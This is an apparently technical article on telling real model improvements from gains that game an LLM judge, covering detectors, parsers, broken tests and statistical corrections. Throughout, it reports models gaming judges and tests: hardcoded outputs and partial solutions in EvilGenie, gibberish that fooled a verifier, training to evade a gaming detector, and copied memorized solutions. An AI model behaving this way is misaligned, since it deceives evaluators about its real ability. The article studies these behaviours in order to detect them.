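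For a promotion decision, removing the suspicious feature is usually more informative than adding it. In the running example, the team could turn both versions' outputs into plain paragraphs. If headings cause the extra acceptances, and the judge still accepts 90% of correct outputs, the candidate's pass rate should fall from 78% to about 66% and the incumbent's from 70% to about 68%. The candidate would then score lower than the incumbent, in line with its lower accuracy. If the rates stay near 78% and 70%, the headings are not the cause and the team needs to look for another one.

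Even a careful rewrite can change things nobody asked for. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever else they told it to change. In one test, they put typos into film reviews that began with a vowel and had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which would suggest that the reward model gives lower scores to reviews that begin with a vowel. But when they had GPT-4o change the opening back to a vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6, so the gain had come from the corrected typos.

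Their remedy is to compare two rewritten texts and leave the original out. To measure the effect of headings on a plain answer, a team would first have a model add headings, then have it remove them from the result:

effect of headings = score of first rewrite − score of second rewrite

If the rewriter fixed a typo or a wrong date in the first step, the correction is in both texts and cancels out when their scores are compared. This works if the rewriter makes about the same side changes whether it is adding or removing headings, and if those changes add the same amount to the score with or without headings. A rewriter that invents background facts only when it adds headings would break the first condition. The method is cheap, at roughly $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. Reber and colleagues tested it on reward models, but it needs only a score, so you can also use it with a judge.

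Someone still has to check that the rewrites preserve the original content. *VoirDire* (2026) warns that a widely used set of formatting rewrites can also rephrase or expand the answers. *Content vs. Form* (2026), which studies essay scoring, used GPT-4o to compare each rewrite with its original and discarded any whose substance had changed. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) had two people check 320 pairs of research ideas for changes in the question, mechanism, method and other substance. A promotion team can automate part of this check with a script that confirms every number, name and final answer is still there.

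### Blind grading

Blind graders should see every output in the same plain format and in random order, so that the layout can't sway them. Suppose they grade 60 disputed outputs from each version and find 6 correct in each sample. Applying that 10% to all the disputed outputs raises the candidate's total from 580 to about 606 and the incumbent's from 620 to about 634, so the fall in accuracy shrinks from 4 points to 2.8.

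The small samples make that correction uncertain by about 2 points either way. Combined with the uncertainty from the choice of test items, this makes the interval include zero. If the decision depends on the difference, the team should have all 400 disputed outputs graded, which removes the uncertainty from sampling them.

Disputed outputs can't show how accurate the judge is in general, because mistakes are most likely there. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for gaming by AI agents, used two judges that agreed on 93.6% of runs. Humans blindly labeled 31 runs, chosen mainly for their difficulty, and each judge matched the human label in only 19 of the 25 clear cases. *BAITBENCH* rightly treats this as an audit of disagreements, not an estimate of judge accuracy. A team that also wants to estimate accuracy should have humans label a random sample of the outputs on which its judge and objective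 measure agree.

### The Evaluator Stress Test

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, automate the reformatting check so that it can run during training. For each output, their Evaluator Stress Test generates five variants with a different format and five with different content. The format variants might turn paragraphs into bullets or remove headings. The content variants paraphrase the text or extract its main points while keeping the layout. The judge scores them all, and the test calculates:

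format effect = original score − average score of format variants

content effect = original score − average score of content variants

G = format effect ÷ (format effect + content effect + ε)

ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A high G is supposed to mean that the score depends more on format than on content. In the paper's example of a real improvement, the format effect is 0.08 and the content effect is 0.15, so G is about 0.35. The test flags an output when G exceeds 0.6, a threshold chosen on separate human-labelled data.

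Automatic audits check that each variant keeps the original's meaning. One model measures the similarity of the two texts, which must exceed 0.85. Another estimates the probability that each text follows from the other, which must exceed 0.7 in both directions. About 94% of format variants and 92% of content variants passed. The test wrongly flagged legitimate outputs 6.2% of the time when format variants passed the audits and 18.3% when they failed. In 23 cases, a variant passed even though human raters saw a change in meaning, and the gaming scores for those cases were unreliable.

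The full system has two more detectors. One flags outputs whose answers improve while their reasoning gets worse. The other tracks the correlation between judge scores and human scores, and triggers when the drop in correlation exceeds the average drop by more than two standard deviations. In the summarization runs with GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints, and the detector triggered at the fourth. Akter and colleagues write that the system needs no new human labels after calibration, apart from occasional recalibration. But calculating the correlation on new outputs requires new human scores, so a team should budget for them.

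The main experiment covered four tasks, two sizes of Llama 3, two training methods and two judges, and human raters labelled 1,200 instances. Akter and colleagues report that 74.2% of the instances the system flagged were gamed (precision) and that it flagged 78.6% of the gamed instances (recall). The median warning came three checkpoints before human raters preferred the model's outputs less than half the time.

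F1 combines precision and recall into one number. The system's F1 was 0.734, compared with 0.694 for correlation tracking without the stress test and 0.534 for a detector that looked only at length. The paper gives two sets of overall figures, and this F1 matches the lower set, a precision of 71.7% and a recall of 75.2%. The higher set, 74.2% and 78.6%, would give an F1 of 0.763. The higher set is also identical to the result for summarization with the GPT-4 judge, the best of the eight combinations in the paper's table, so it is unlikely to be the average, and the lower set is safer to use.

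The stress test and the correlation detector caught different kinds of gaming. This table gives the share of gamed instances that each one detected:

| Type of gaming | Stress test | Correlation detector | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident false claims | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with the user | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

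A candidate that passes a reformatting test may still be gaming the judge. An invented citation, for example, raises the judge's score as much in a paragraph as in a bulleted list, so changing the format doesn't expose it.

### Problems with the ratio

Akter and colleagues state that G lies between 0 and 1, but this is true only if neither effect is negative. In their own example of gaming, the format effect is 0.31 and the content effect is −0.12, so G is about 1.6 and the output is still flagged. If the content effect were −0.40 instead, G would be about −3.4 and the output would pass, even though there would be stronger evidence that the score doesn't come from the content.

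The direction of the format change causes a similar problem. In the summarization runs, adding bullets and headings raised scores by 0.23 on average, which the paper treats as a sign of format exploitation. But by the paper's definition, the format effect is negative when a variant scores higher than the original. The increase also means that formatting could still raise the outputs' scores, as with the suspect model that gained 10 points in Su's first test. A team should record the effects of adding and removing structure separately.

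The content variants are an even greater weakness. A paraphrase that passes the audits means the same as the original, so a judge that scores only correctness should give both the same score. The content effect is then close to zero, and G approaches 1 as soon as format has any positive effect. With a format effect of 0.05 and a content effect of 0.01, G is 0.83, and the test flags an output whose score barely depends on format. A better content change would damage the answer, for example by replacing a correct figure with a wrong one or deleting a necessary step. A good judge should then score the answer much lower. If it doesn't, the team has found a fault in the judge without calculating a ratio.

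The paper also reports that the stress test achieved 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall in games and simulated control tasks. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same figures for a set of six detectors, none of which alters the format or content of anything, so the figures are not evidence that perturbing an output works.

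Models can also learn to evade the detector. Akter and colleagues used a description of the detector to train models to keep gaming the judge while staying stable under the detector's perturbations. Precision fell to 65.9% and recall to 68.7%, while the share of legitimate outputs flagged rose from 5.1% to 12.3%. Precision would fall further if gaming were rarer than in this experiment, where it occurred in about 17% of instances.

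## False alarms and missed cases

A team that uses a divergence check can hold back a candidate whose improvement is real (a false alarm) or promote one whose gain is gamed (a miss). Many false alarms come from the objective measure, which teams often treat as the reliable half of the comparison.

### Chance, and testing many measures at once

If two versions are equally good, a test at the 5% level still reports a difference one time in 20. Few teams look at only one measure. With 20 independent measures, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

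1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of measures. With 20 measures, each test uses a 0.25% level, and the overall chance of a false alarm falls back to just under 5%. The fall in accuracy in the running example would still be significant, because it is 3.4 standard errors from zero and the stricter cutoff is about 3.0.

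But a stricter threshold misses more real losses. The table gives the chance of detecting a true 4-point fall in accuracy when items are gained and lost at the rates in the running example.

| Test items | One measure, 5% level | Twenty measures, 0.25% level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19% | 3% |
| 300 | 46% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 65% |
| 2,000 | over 99% | 96% |

A team can avoid most of this loss by naming one deciding measure before the run. The other 19 then serve only as leads, and if any of them falls, the team retests it on fresh items. A fall due to chance has about a 2.5% probability of appearing again in the retest.

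### Answers that the grading script can't read

Before a script can compare an answer with the stored one, a parser has to find the answer in the output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows how much the choice of parser can affect measured accuracy. Qwen3-8B answered the 1,319 GSM8K test problems once, and three parsers then processed the same saved text. Taking the last number in each output gave an accuracy of 90.4%. Taking the number after a required marker gave 87.9%, and a looser search for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.6%.

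A parser that fails equally often on both versions mostly shrinks the measured difference between them, but failure rates can differ widely even within one model family. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching parser failed on 4.9% of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model's answers to GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and on 21.2% of the 70-billion-parameter version's answers. For a team moving from the small model to the large one, the share of answers the parser could read would fall by 16 percentage points.

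Changing the output format that a prompt asks for can also change one model's score without changing another's. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) had models check claims and reply either with codes or with written labels. On one dataset, 14.0% of the Llama model's results included an invalid answer when it used codes, compared with 8.2% when it used labels. For the Qwen model, the figure was 0.1% or less in both formats.

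A small number of unreadable answers can produce the running example. Suppose the candidate is correct 62% of the time, like the incumbent, but the parser fails on 6.5% of its outputs. Its measured accuracy is then 58%. The judge reads the whole output, so the parser failures don't affect its score, and any rise in that score looks like a strong divergence.

Strong models also have this problem. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest built on linguistics puzzles, better parsing raised one Claude Opus score from 61.0 to 75.1 and one GLM-5.2 score from 30.5 to 45.0. Scores for runs that had already parsed cleanly stayed the same, and no score fell.

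In a more extreme case that Wahi reports, an optimizer changed a prompt to ask for a list of findings instead of a single JSON object. The agent returned a valid list with correct classifications, but the scoring script was written for an object and crashed. Depending on how the surrounding software handled the crash, either the whole run stopped or the prompt scored 0% and the system discarded it. A score of zero makes people look for a fault, which a loss of 4 points usually doesn't.

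The remedy is to count unreadable outputs separately for each version and to rescore the saved outputs with a second parser. If the accuracy change disappears, the team should fix the parser and grade both versions again. However, if other software has to read the product's output, an answer in the wrong format is a real failure and should count as one.

### Tests that reject correct work

Even when the script finds a correct answer, it may mark it wrong. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on Australian clinical policy, originally used exact matching and marked "the entire limb" wrong because the stored answer was "entire_limb". *AusClinBench* counted a result as a reasoning failure when the model was wrong both with and without being given the relevant policy clause. Those failures fell from 168 to 77 after items were converted so that models chose from a list. Scores without the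 clause rose for every model, by 0.3 to 4.8 points, so exact matching may have lowered some models' scores much more than others'. Some of the rise may also have come from the list making the questions easier.

Partial matching has its own version of this fault. One of Wahi's scripts compared the passage an agent quoted from a contract with the passage a reviewer had marked:

overlap = words in both passages ÷ words in either passage

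An answer passed if its overlap with the text the reviewer marked was 50% or more. If the reviewer marked 40 words and the agent quoted only the 18 that mattered, the overlap was 45% and the answer failed. Wahi found that correct answers failed this way when they left out standard wording.

In mathematics, many teams use rule-based verifiers, programs with hand-written rules for deciding whether two answers are equal. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on answers from a strong open model. GPT-4o supplied the reference verdicts, which agreed closely with two human annotators (a kappa of 0.93). At least 98% of the answers each verifier accepted were correct. The table gives the share of correct answers that each verifier accepted.

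| Verifier | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

The paper's main figure is an average of 86%, but that matches the average for the VERL verifier alone. The twelve maths figures average just over 90%. One rejected answer was 45°, while the stored answer was π/4.

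The verifiers also rejected a larger share of the correct answers from stronger models, which is more worrying for a promotion decision. Huang and colleagues explain that only the stronger models solve the complex problems whose answers the rules handle badly. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of the incumbent's correct answers and 88% of the candidate's, and rejects every wrong answer. If the incumbent's measured accuracy is 62% and the candidate's is 58%, their true accuracies are about 65% and 66%, so the candidate is slightly better.

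A hybrid verifier can recover some of the rejected answers by applying the rules first and having a language model review only what they reject. This raised recall by about 3 points in the researchers' tests. In training with one untuned model as the reviewer, it raised average maths scores from 55.0 to 57.3. But when Huang and colleagues fine-tuned that reviewer to verify answers more accurately, its rewards began to exceed those based on GPT-4o's verdicts after about 450 training steps. The model in training had learned to game the reviewer by answering with a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish.

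xVerify, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first, held up better. The 3-billion-parameter model accepted about 1% or less of the fake answers in each of the six main attack types, and its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts throughout training. A team could use a verifier like this to recheck rejected answers from both versions, as long as nobody has trained the candidate against it.

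### The SWE-bench audits

Program tests can also be wrong on a large scale. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark whose 500 problems had already been selected from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed by three engineers. In the new audit, at least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of those 138 problems.

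In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that were not in the task description. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution that gave the function another name failed before its behaviour was checked. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features beyond those described. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three.

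OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing, and broken tests are bound to be common among those, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It represents about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4%). Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. In the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, someone who audited the full set put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were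 too lenient, which can be solved, so the two estimates conflict less than they seem to.

A test can cause a false alarm if a correct solution passes only when it happens to match a hidden detail. If the incumbent saw the original project's code in training and the candidate didn't, the incumbent will match more of those details. If 300 of the hypothetical team's 1,000 items have such tests, the candidate would need to pass only 40 fewer of those items than the incumbent to account for the whole 4-point fall. A test that no solution can pass doesn't cause a false alarm, because both versions fail it.

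Auditing every item takes a lot of work, so the team can start with the 140 items where the two versions got different results. Only those items affect the change in accuracy. Reviewers shouldn't know which version passed each item, or they may look harder for excuses for one version than for the other. If a test is broken, the team should drop or repair the item for both versions.

### Wrong labels

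Systematic mistakes in the stored answers are much more dangerous than random ones, which shrink a difference without reversing it. For example, if 5% of the labels in a yes-or-no task are flipped at random, a true gain of 10 points shows up as 9.

Wahi's contract-review system loaded its labels from the records of human reviewers. The loading software labelled a clause compliant whenever a particular string was missing from the record, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked tax clauses that the law required, but the software labelled it compliant. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, and the judge, following the label, marked the report as a mistake.

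An optimizer running on these scores treated the correct reports as the failure to fix and deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. The new prompt matched the labels more closely but made the agent worse at its job. A divergence check using the same labels would have produced both a false alarm and a missed case. It would have penalized a candidate for correct tax warnings and passed the prompt that had lost them.

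Software that loads labels should stop with an error when a field is missing, not fill in a default. When several good versions contradict a label in the same way, it also helps to recheck that label against what the human reviewer wrote.

### A real trade-off

In Anthropic's example, clearer explanations came with fewer refunds. Flagging a real trade-off like this as gaming would be a false alarm, even though the loss is real.

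The judge's grading instructions narrow the possible explanations. In the running example, if the judge accepts 90% of right outputs from both versions, it accepts 36 fewer right outputs from the candidate and 116 more wrong ones. If the judge was told only to decide whether the answer is correct, a trade-off between correctness and some other quality can't explain this pattern. If the rubric also rewards clarity, the candidate's wrong answers may be clearer. The team can then ask blind readers to rate clarity alone. If they also prefer the candidate, the trade-off is real.

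### How often an alarm is right

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common gaming is, as well as on the detector. Akter and colleagues report that their full system, built around the Evaluator Stress Test, caught 78.6% of gamed outputs and wrongly flagged 6.2% of legitimate ones, in data where 17.1% of outputs were gamed. Out of 1,000 outputs, that gives:

correct alarms = 171 × 0.786 = 134

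false alarms = 829 × 0.062 = 51

About 72% of the alarms are correct. If only 2% of outputs are gamed, the same detector gives 16 correct alarms and 61 false ones, so about 21% of its alarms are correct.

Akter and colleagues also tried accepting only rewrites that stayed very close to the original meaning. This lowered the false-alarm rate to 3.1%, but also lowered the share of gamed outputs caught to 71.3%. If 2% of outputs were gamed, about 32% of alarms would be correct. Adding a second check improves this figure more, if its errors are independent of the first check's. With both checks at the original rates and 2% of outputs gamed, flagging an output only when both checks agree would make about 77% of alarms correct, but would catch only 62% of gamed outputs.

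*EvilGenie* cites METR's findings that GPT-5 gamed its tasks in 18 of 789 runs (2.3%) and that METR's monitor missed 16.7% of gamed runs and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest ones. Over 789 runs, those rates would give about 15 correct alarms and 35 false ones.

Nobody has a good figure for how many candidate models have judge-gamed improvements, and the number surely varies with how the models were made. Haosen Wang trained models directly against a judge, and judge acceptance rose in every run that recorded it, with little or no gain in accuracy. An alarm is probably right for a candidate made that way. But if the team bought the model from an outside supplier that never had access to the team's judge, the team should suspect the parser first.

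### Gaming that the check misses

The most common misses come from small samples, like the 100-item test. Most of Wahi's test suites had fewer than 20 cases, so a single case could move the score by more than 5 percentage points.

A large test set can still miss harm that affects only a small share of the items. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 items ask for citations, and the candidate invents sources on 10 more of them than the incumbent. That is a loss of 20 points on citations but only 1 point overall, which is less than the standard error. Reporting citations separately would expose the loss, but each added measure brings another chance of a false alarm. It makes sense to add measures for the skills that the judge's known biases are most likely to damage.

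The objective test may also not cover the damaged skill. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, a model that learned to praise itself got much worse at following instructions while its score on a general benchmark went up. Even a test of the right skill can be too lenient. OpenAI's engineers judged this the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, whose tests checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. The AI-assisted review found this fault in only 4.1%.

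### When the objective test is gamed too

If a candidate games both the judge and the objective test, both scores rise and a check for divergence can miss it. *EvilGenie* measured how coding agents do this. It used 154 hard programming-contest problems. For each one, the agent worked in a folder containing the problem, a file for its solution, most of the tests and the script that ran them, all of which it could read or edit. The benchmark hid the other 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem.

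Some agents wrote the expected outputs straight into their programs. Others wrote solutions that worked on many test inputs but didn't solve the general problem, for example by always printing 0 for large inputs. For nine problems, the tests were unfair because they accepted only one of several valid answers or contradicted the task.

| Agent | Hardcoded answers, 145 sound problems | Partial solutions, 145 sound problems | Hardcoded answers, 9 unfair problems |
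|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4 of 9 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 20.7% | 3 of 9 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0% | 0% | 2 of 9 |

Nine problems are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the contrast is large. An honest solution has no reliable way to pass an unfair test, so the only solutions that pass may be gamed ones. Repairing such a test therefore removes a source of both false alarms and gaming.

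The hidden tests produced both false alarms and missed cases. Across all the problems, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Four of these were honest attempts that were too slow or overlooked an unusual input, and each failed only one hidden test. Six of Claude's partial solutions to sound problems passed all the visible tests, and three of those also passed the hidden ones.

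A language model that read the code did better. It was given the problem and the final program and told to look for hardcoded answers and similar tricks. On the sound problems, GPT-4.1 made no errors, while GPT-5 wrongly flagged one legitimate program and missed no known case of gaming. GPT-5 also identified partial solutions that had passed every test.

These results rest on about a dozen gamed submissions, and people reviewed mainly those that some detector had flagged, so the figures would miss gaming that fooled every detector. *EvilGenie* also notes that judges have done worse on larger codebases. Still, the result suggests that a judge that looks only for shortcuts would be an easy addition to a promotion check. It may catch a gamed program that a judge that rewards good-looking code might give full marks. As with any second check, its verdict should not be used in training.

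Models can also pass tests by reproducing memorized answers. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the auditors considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task never mentioned, and the model's reasoning included information about the parameter from the project's release notes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories. A judge would have had little reason to object to those solutions, since the code was correct.

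A team that reads only disputed outputs will never see gamed outputs that passed both measures, so it should also read a random sample of those that passed. If all 60 outputs in a sample are honest, up to about 5% of the outputs that passed both measures could still be gamed. The hypothetical candidate has 522 such outputs, so 5% is about 26 outputs, or 2.6 points of accuracy.

### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

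If the only choices are to promote the candidate or reject it, the team should reject when:

chance that the gain is gamed > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If promoting a gamed candidate is ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, the threshold for rejection is about 9%, so an alarm that is right 21% of the time is enough to reject. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the same alarm is not enough. The team can usually investigate before deciding. Reading 60 outputs takes a person perhaps a day, which is a small loss compared with either mistake, so even an alarm that is usually wrong can be worth having.

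The costs also determine how sensitive the detector should be. The table compares the two settings of Akter and colleagues' detector over 1,000 cases.

| Share gamed | Setting | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.2% false-alarm rate | 61 | 4 |
| 2% | 3.1% false-alarm rate | 30 | 6 |
| 17.1% | 6.2% false-alarm rate | 51 | 37 |
| 17.1% | 3.1% false-alarm rate | 26 | 49 |

When gaming is rare, the stricter setting avoids about 30 false alarms for every one or two extra misses, which is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 20 times as harmful as a false alarm. When the gaming rate is 17.1%, the stricter setting stops being worthwhile once a miss is just over twice as harmful. A miss is likely to be far more harmful than that when the team can't easily withdraw the candidate or will start the next round of training from it.

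## Combining judge scores and objective results in one estimate

Many teams want a single number to rank candidates by, and the quickest way to get one is to average the judge score and the objective result. In the running example, the judge pass rate rises 8 points and accuracy falls 4. If w is the weight on the judge:

combined change = w × 8 + (1 − w) × (−4) = 12w − 4

The result is positive whenever w is above one third. With equal weights it is +2 points, so a candidate that gets 40 fewer items right than the incumbent looks like a modest improvement. If the judge's changes and the objective changes are uncorrelated across items, the improvement would also look statistically significant, because the average has a standard error of 0.9 points and an interval of 0.2 to 3.8, which excludes zero.

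Choosing the weights by a statistical rule doesn't help. The usual rule gives more weight to the more precise estimate. Here, it puts 42% of the weight on the judge and gives a combined change of +1.0. But the rule assumes that both numbers are unbiased estimates of the same thing, and the 12-point gap between them is strong evidence that they aren't.

### What an average can hide

An average sets an exchange rate between the two measures, and a gain on one can pay for a loss on the other:

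largest accuracy loss hidden = judge gain × w ÷ (1 − w)

The incumbent's judge pass rate is 70%, so a candidate can gain at most 30 points on that score. With equal weights, that gain would offset a 30-point fall in accuracy. With 10% of the weight on the judge, it would offset a fall of only 3.3 points. A small weight therefore limits how much lost accuracy the judge score can offset, but anyone who optimizes the average will still raise whichever score is easier to raise. In the training run from *What Broke & Why*, the combined reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

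An average is reasonable when the two scores measure different qualities, the team would accept a loss in one for a gain in the other, and nobody has optimized the candidate against either score. A team that runs a refund service might decide that a 3-point gain in clarity is worth a 1-point loss in completed refunds. The team should set the weights according to its priorities before it sees the results. An average is also good enough for a rough sorting of early drafts, where a mistake does little harm. Wahi avoids this tradeoff in prompt optimization by having the system reject any change that fails a mechanical check, even if the model that reviews changes has approved it.

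### Correcting the pass rate

A team can try to remove the bias from a score instead of averaging it with a better one. This is worth considering when trusted labels are expensive. Suppose only experts can establish correctness in the running example, and the team can afford to have them label 200 of each version's 1,000 outputs, while the judge grades all 1,000. True accuracy is still 62% for the incumbent and 58% for the candidate, but the team doesn't know that.

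One correction comes from medicine. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for model judges. It solves the pass-rate formula for accuracy:

accuracy = (pass rate − judge false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − judge false-positive rate)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30% passes 66% of outputs, the estimated true pass rate is (66 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30), or 60%.

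The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the outputs being scored as on the calibration set. The share of correct outputs can differ between the two. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, that share was 50% in the test data and ranged from 25% to 75% in the calibration data, and the correction remained unbiased. Reusing error rates from one labeled set for every later model still requires the judge to have those same error rates on each model's outputs.

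The price is a large variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + a² × s(1 − s)/m₁] ÷ (s + c − 1)²

Here p is the pass rate on n unlabelled outputs, a is accuracy, s is sensitivity (the share of correct outputs the judge accepts) and c is specificity (the share of wrong outputs it rejects). The calibration set has m₀ wrong outputs and m₁ correct ones. Dividing by s + c − 1 magnifies every other error. If s + c − 1 is 0.4, the standard error becomes 2.5 times as large.

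Lee and colleagues worked out when this correction beats averaging the expert labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even when the judge can grade unlimited extra outputs. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval. When they applied the correction to six models on Chatbot Arena, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. They estimated each model's error rates from its own comparisons, so the result doesn't show that a team can reuse error rates from another model.

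### Prediction-powered inference

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the Rogan-Gladen correction with prediction-powered inference (PPI). PPI measures how much the judge overstates accuracy on the labelled outputs and subtracts that from its pass rate on the rest:

accuracy = pass rate on unlabelled outputs − (pass rate on labelled outputs − accuracy on labelled outputs)

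In a typical sample of 200 of the candidate's outputs, the judge accepts 156 and the experts find 116 correct. The judge therefore overstates accuracy by 20 points, which prediction-powered inference (PPI) subtracts from its 78% pass rate to estimate an accuracy of 58%. The team doesn't need to know the judge's sensitivity or specificity, but the labelled outputs must be a random sample of the outputs the team is scoring.

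A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the estimate relies on the judge:

accuracy = accuracy on labelled outputs + λ × (pass rate on unlabelled outputs − pass rate on labelled outputs)

At λ = 1 this is plain PPI, and at λ = 0 it is the labels alone. The best value with n unlabelled and m labelled outputs is:

λ = n/(n + m) × covariance of labels and verdicts ÷ variance of verdicts

If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to correctness, their covariance with it is zero and PPI++ gives them no weight. The Rogan-Gladen correction is undefined in this case because its denominator is zero.

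Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has smaller variance in large samples than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge better than chance, and that a well-tuned PPI++ has the smallest possible variance for pass-or-fail grades. They checked this on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a tenth of the votes as labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI, and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen, where the widest average covers nearly every possible win rate.

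The variance formulas give these standard errors for the running example, with 200 labelled and 800 unlabelled outputs from each version. The calculation assumes that the judge accepts 95% of correct outputs from both versions, which is slightly more favourable to the judge than assuming 90%. Its specificity must then be about 71% on the incumbent and 45% on the candidate to produce the same pass rates.

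| Method | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 3.4 points | 3.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 4.3 points | 7.3 points |
| PPI | 3.1 points | 3.6 points |
| PPI++ | 2.7 points | 3.1 points |

For the candidate, plain PPI is slightly less precise than the labels alone, because the judge makes so many mistakes on the candidate's outputs that correcting them adds more noise than the extra verdicts remove. PPI++ is still slightly more precise than the labels alone.

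### Reusing the incumbent's labels

The team probably has labels for the incumbent already, and new ones cost money. It may decide to correct both versions with the error rates it measured on the incumbent. Each method then assumes that something about the judge has stayed the same, and the gamed candidate breaks all of these assumptions:

| Method | What it assumes is the same for both versions | Candidate's estimated accuracy | Reported change |
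|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 74% | +12 |
| PPI | How much the judge overstates accuracy | 70% | +8 |
| Conditional calibration | Share of accepted, and of rejected, outputs that are right | 68% | +6 |
| True values | – | 58% | −4 |

The Rogan-Gladen estimate is the least accurate, showing a 12-point gain when the candidate actually lost 4 points. If the sensitivity were 90%, the estimate would be 77% for the candidate and 15 points for the gain.

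The algebra shows why sharing can't work here. Equal error rates would shrink a true difference, so the shared correction enlarges the judge's difference to compensate:

corrected change = judge change ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge is better than chance, the Rogan-Gladen correction can never reverse its verdict. Fiedler also proves that PPI++ has the same limitation when a team shares one calibration set and tunes PPI++ to be unbiased under equal error rates. In that case, λ has to be 1 ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate.

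Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length or style can change a judge's error rates, and suggest measuring and correcting for the rates separately within groups, such as short and long answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* has a similar option for splitting the data. In the running example, the judge was about equally lenient towards wrong outputs with headings whichever version wrote them, so correcting outputs with and without headings separately could remove much of the bias. But the team would first have to suspect that headings affect the judge. Also, only 40 of the incumbent's 380 wrong outputs have headings, so a random sample of 200 outputs would contain about 8 of them, too few to measure an error rate.

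*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes learning from one model's labels how to convert judge scores into expected quality, then checking whether that conversion holds for each new model. To check, a team labels a small sample of the new model's responses and tests whether the conversion's average error is zero. If it isn't, the team learns a new conversion or declines to report a figure for that model. In a trial on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, with GPT-5 supplying the reference labels, the original conversion passed for three new versions and failed for one instructed to be unhelpful.

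A gamed candidate would be harder to catch than a deliberately unhelpful model. In the running example, conditional calibration overstates the candidate's accuracy by about 10 points. With 200 labels, the standard error of the estimated overstatement is about 3 points, so the audit would usually detect it. With 50 labels, the standard error is about 6 points, and the audit would miss the overstatement more often than not.

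### How far the candidate's own labels go

With 200 labels on the candidate's own outputs, the PPI estimate is centred on 58% with a standard error of 3.6 points. Using these labels removes the bias, but the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 65%. Even if the team knew the incumbent's accuracy exactly, it couldn't tell whether the candidate was better or worse.

Labelling the same 200 items for both versions helps more than changing the formula. The paired difference from the labels alone has a standard error of 2.6 points, which gives an interval of −9.2 to +1.2. The interval still includes zero, but a gain of more than about one point now looks unlikely.

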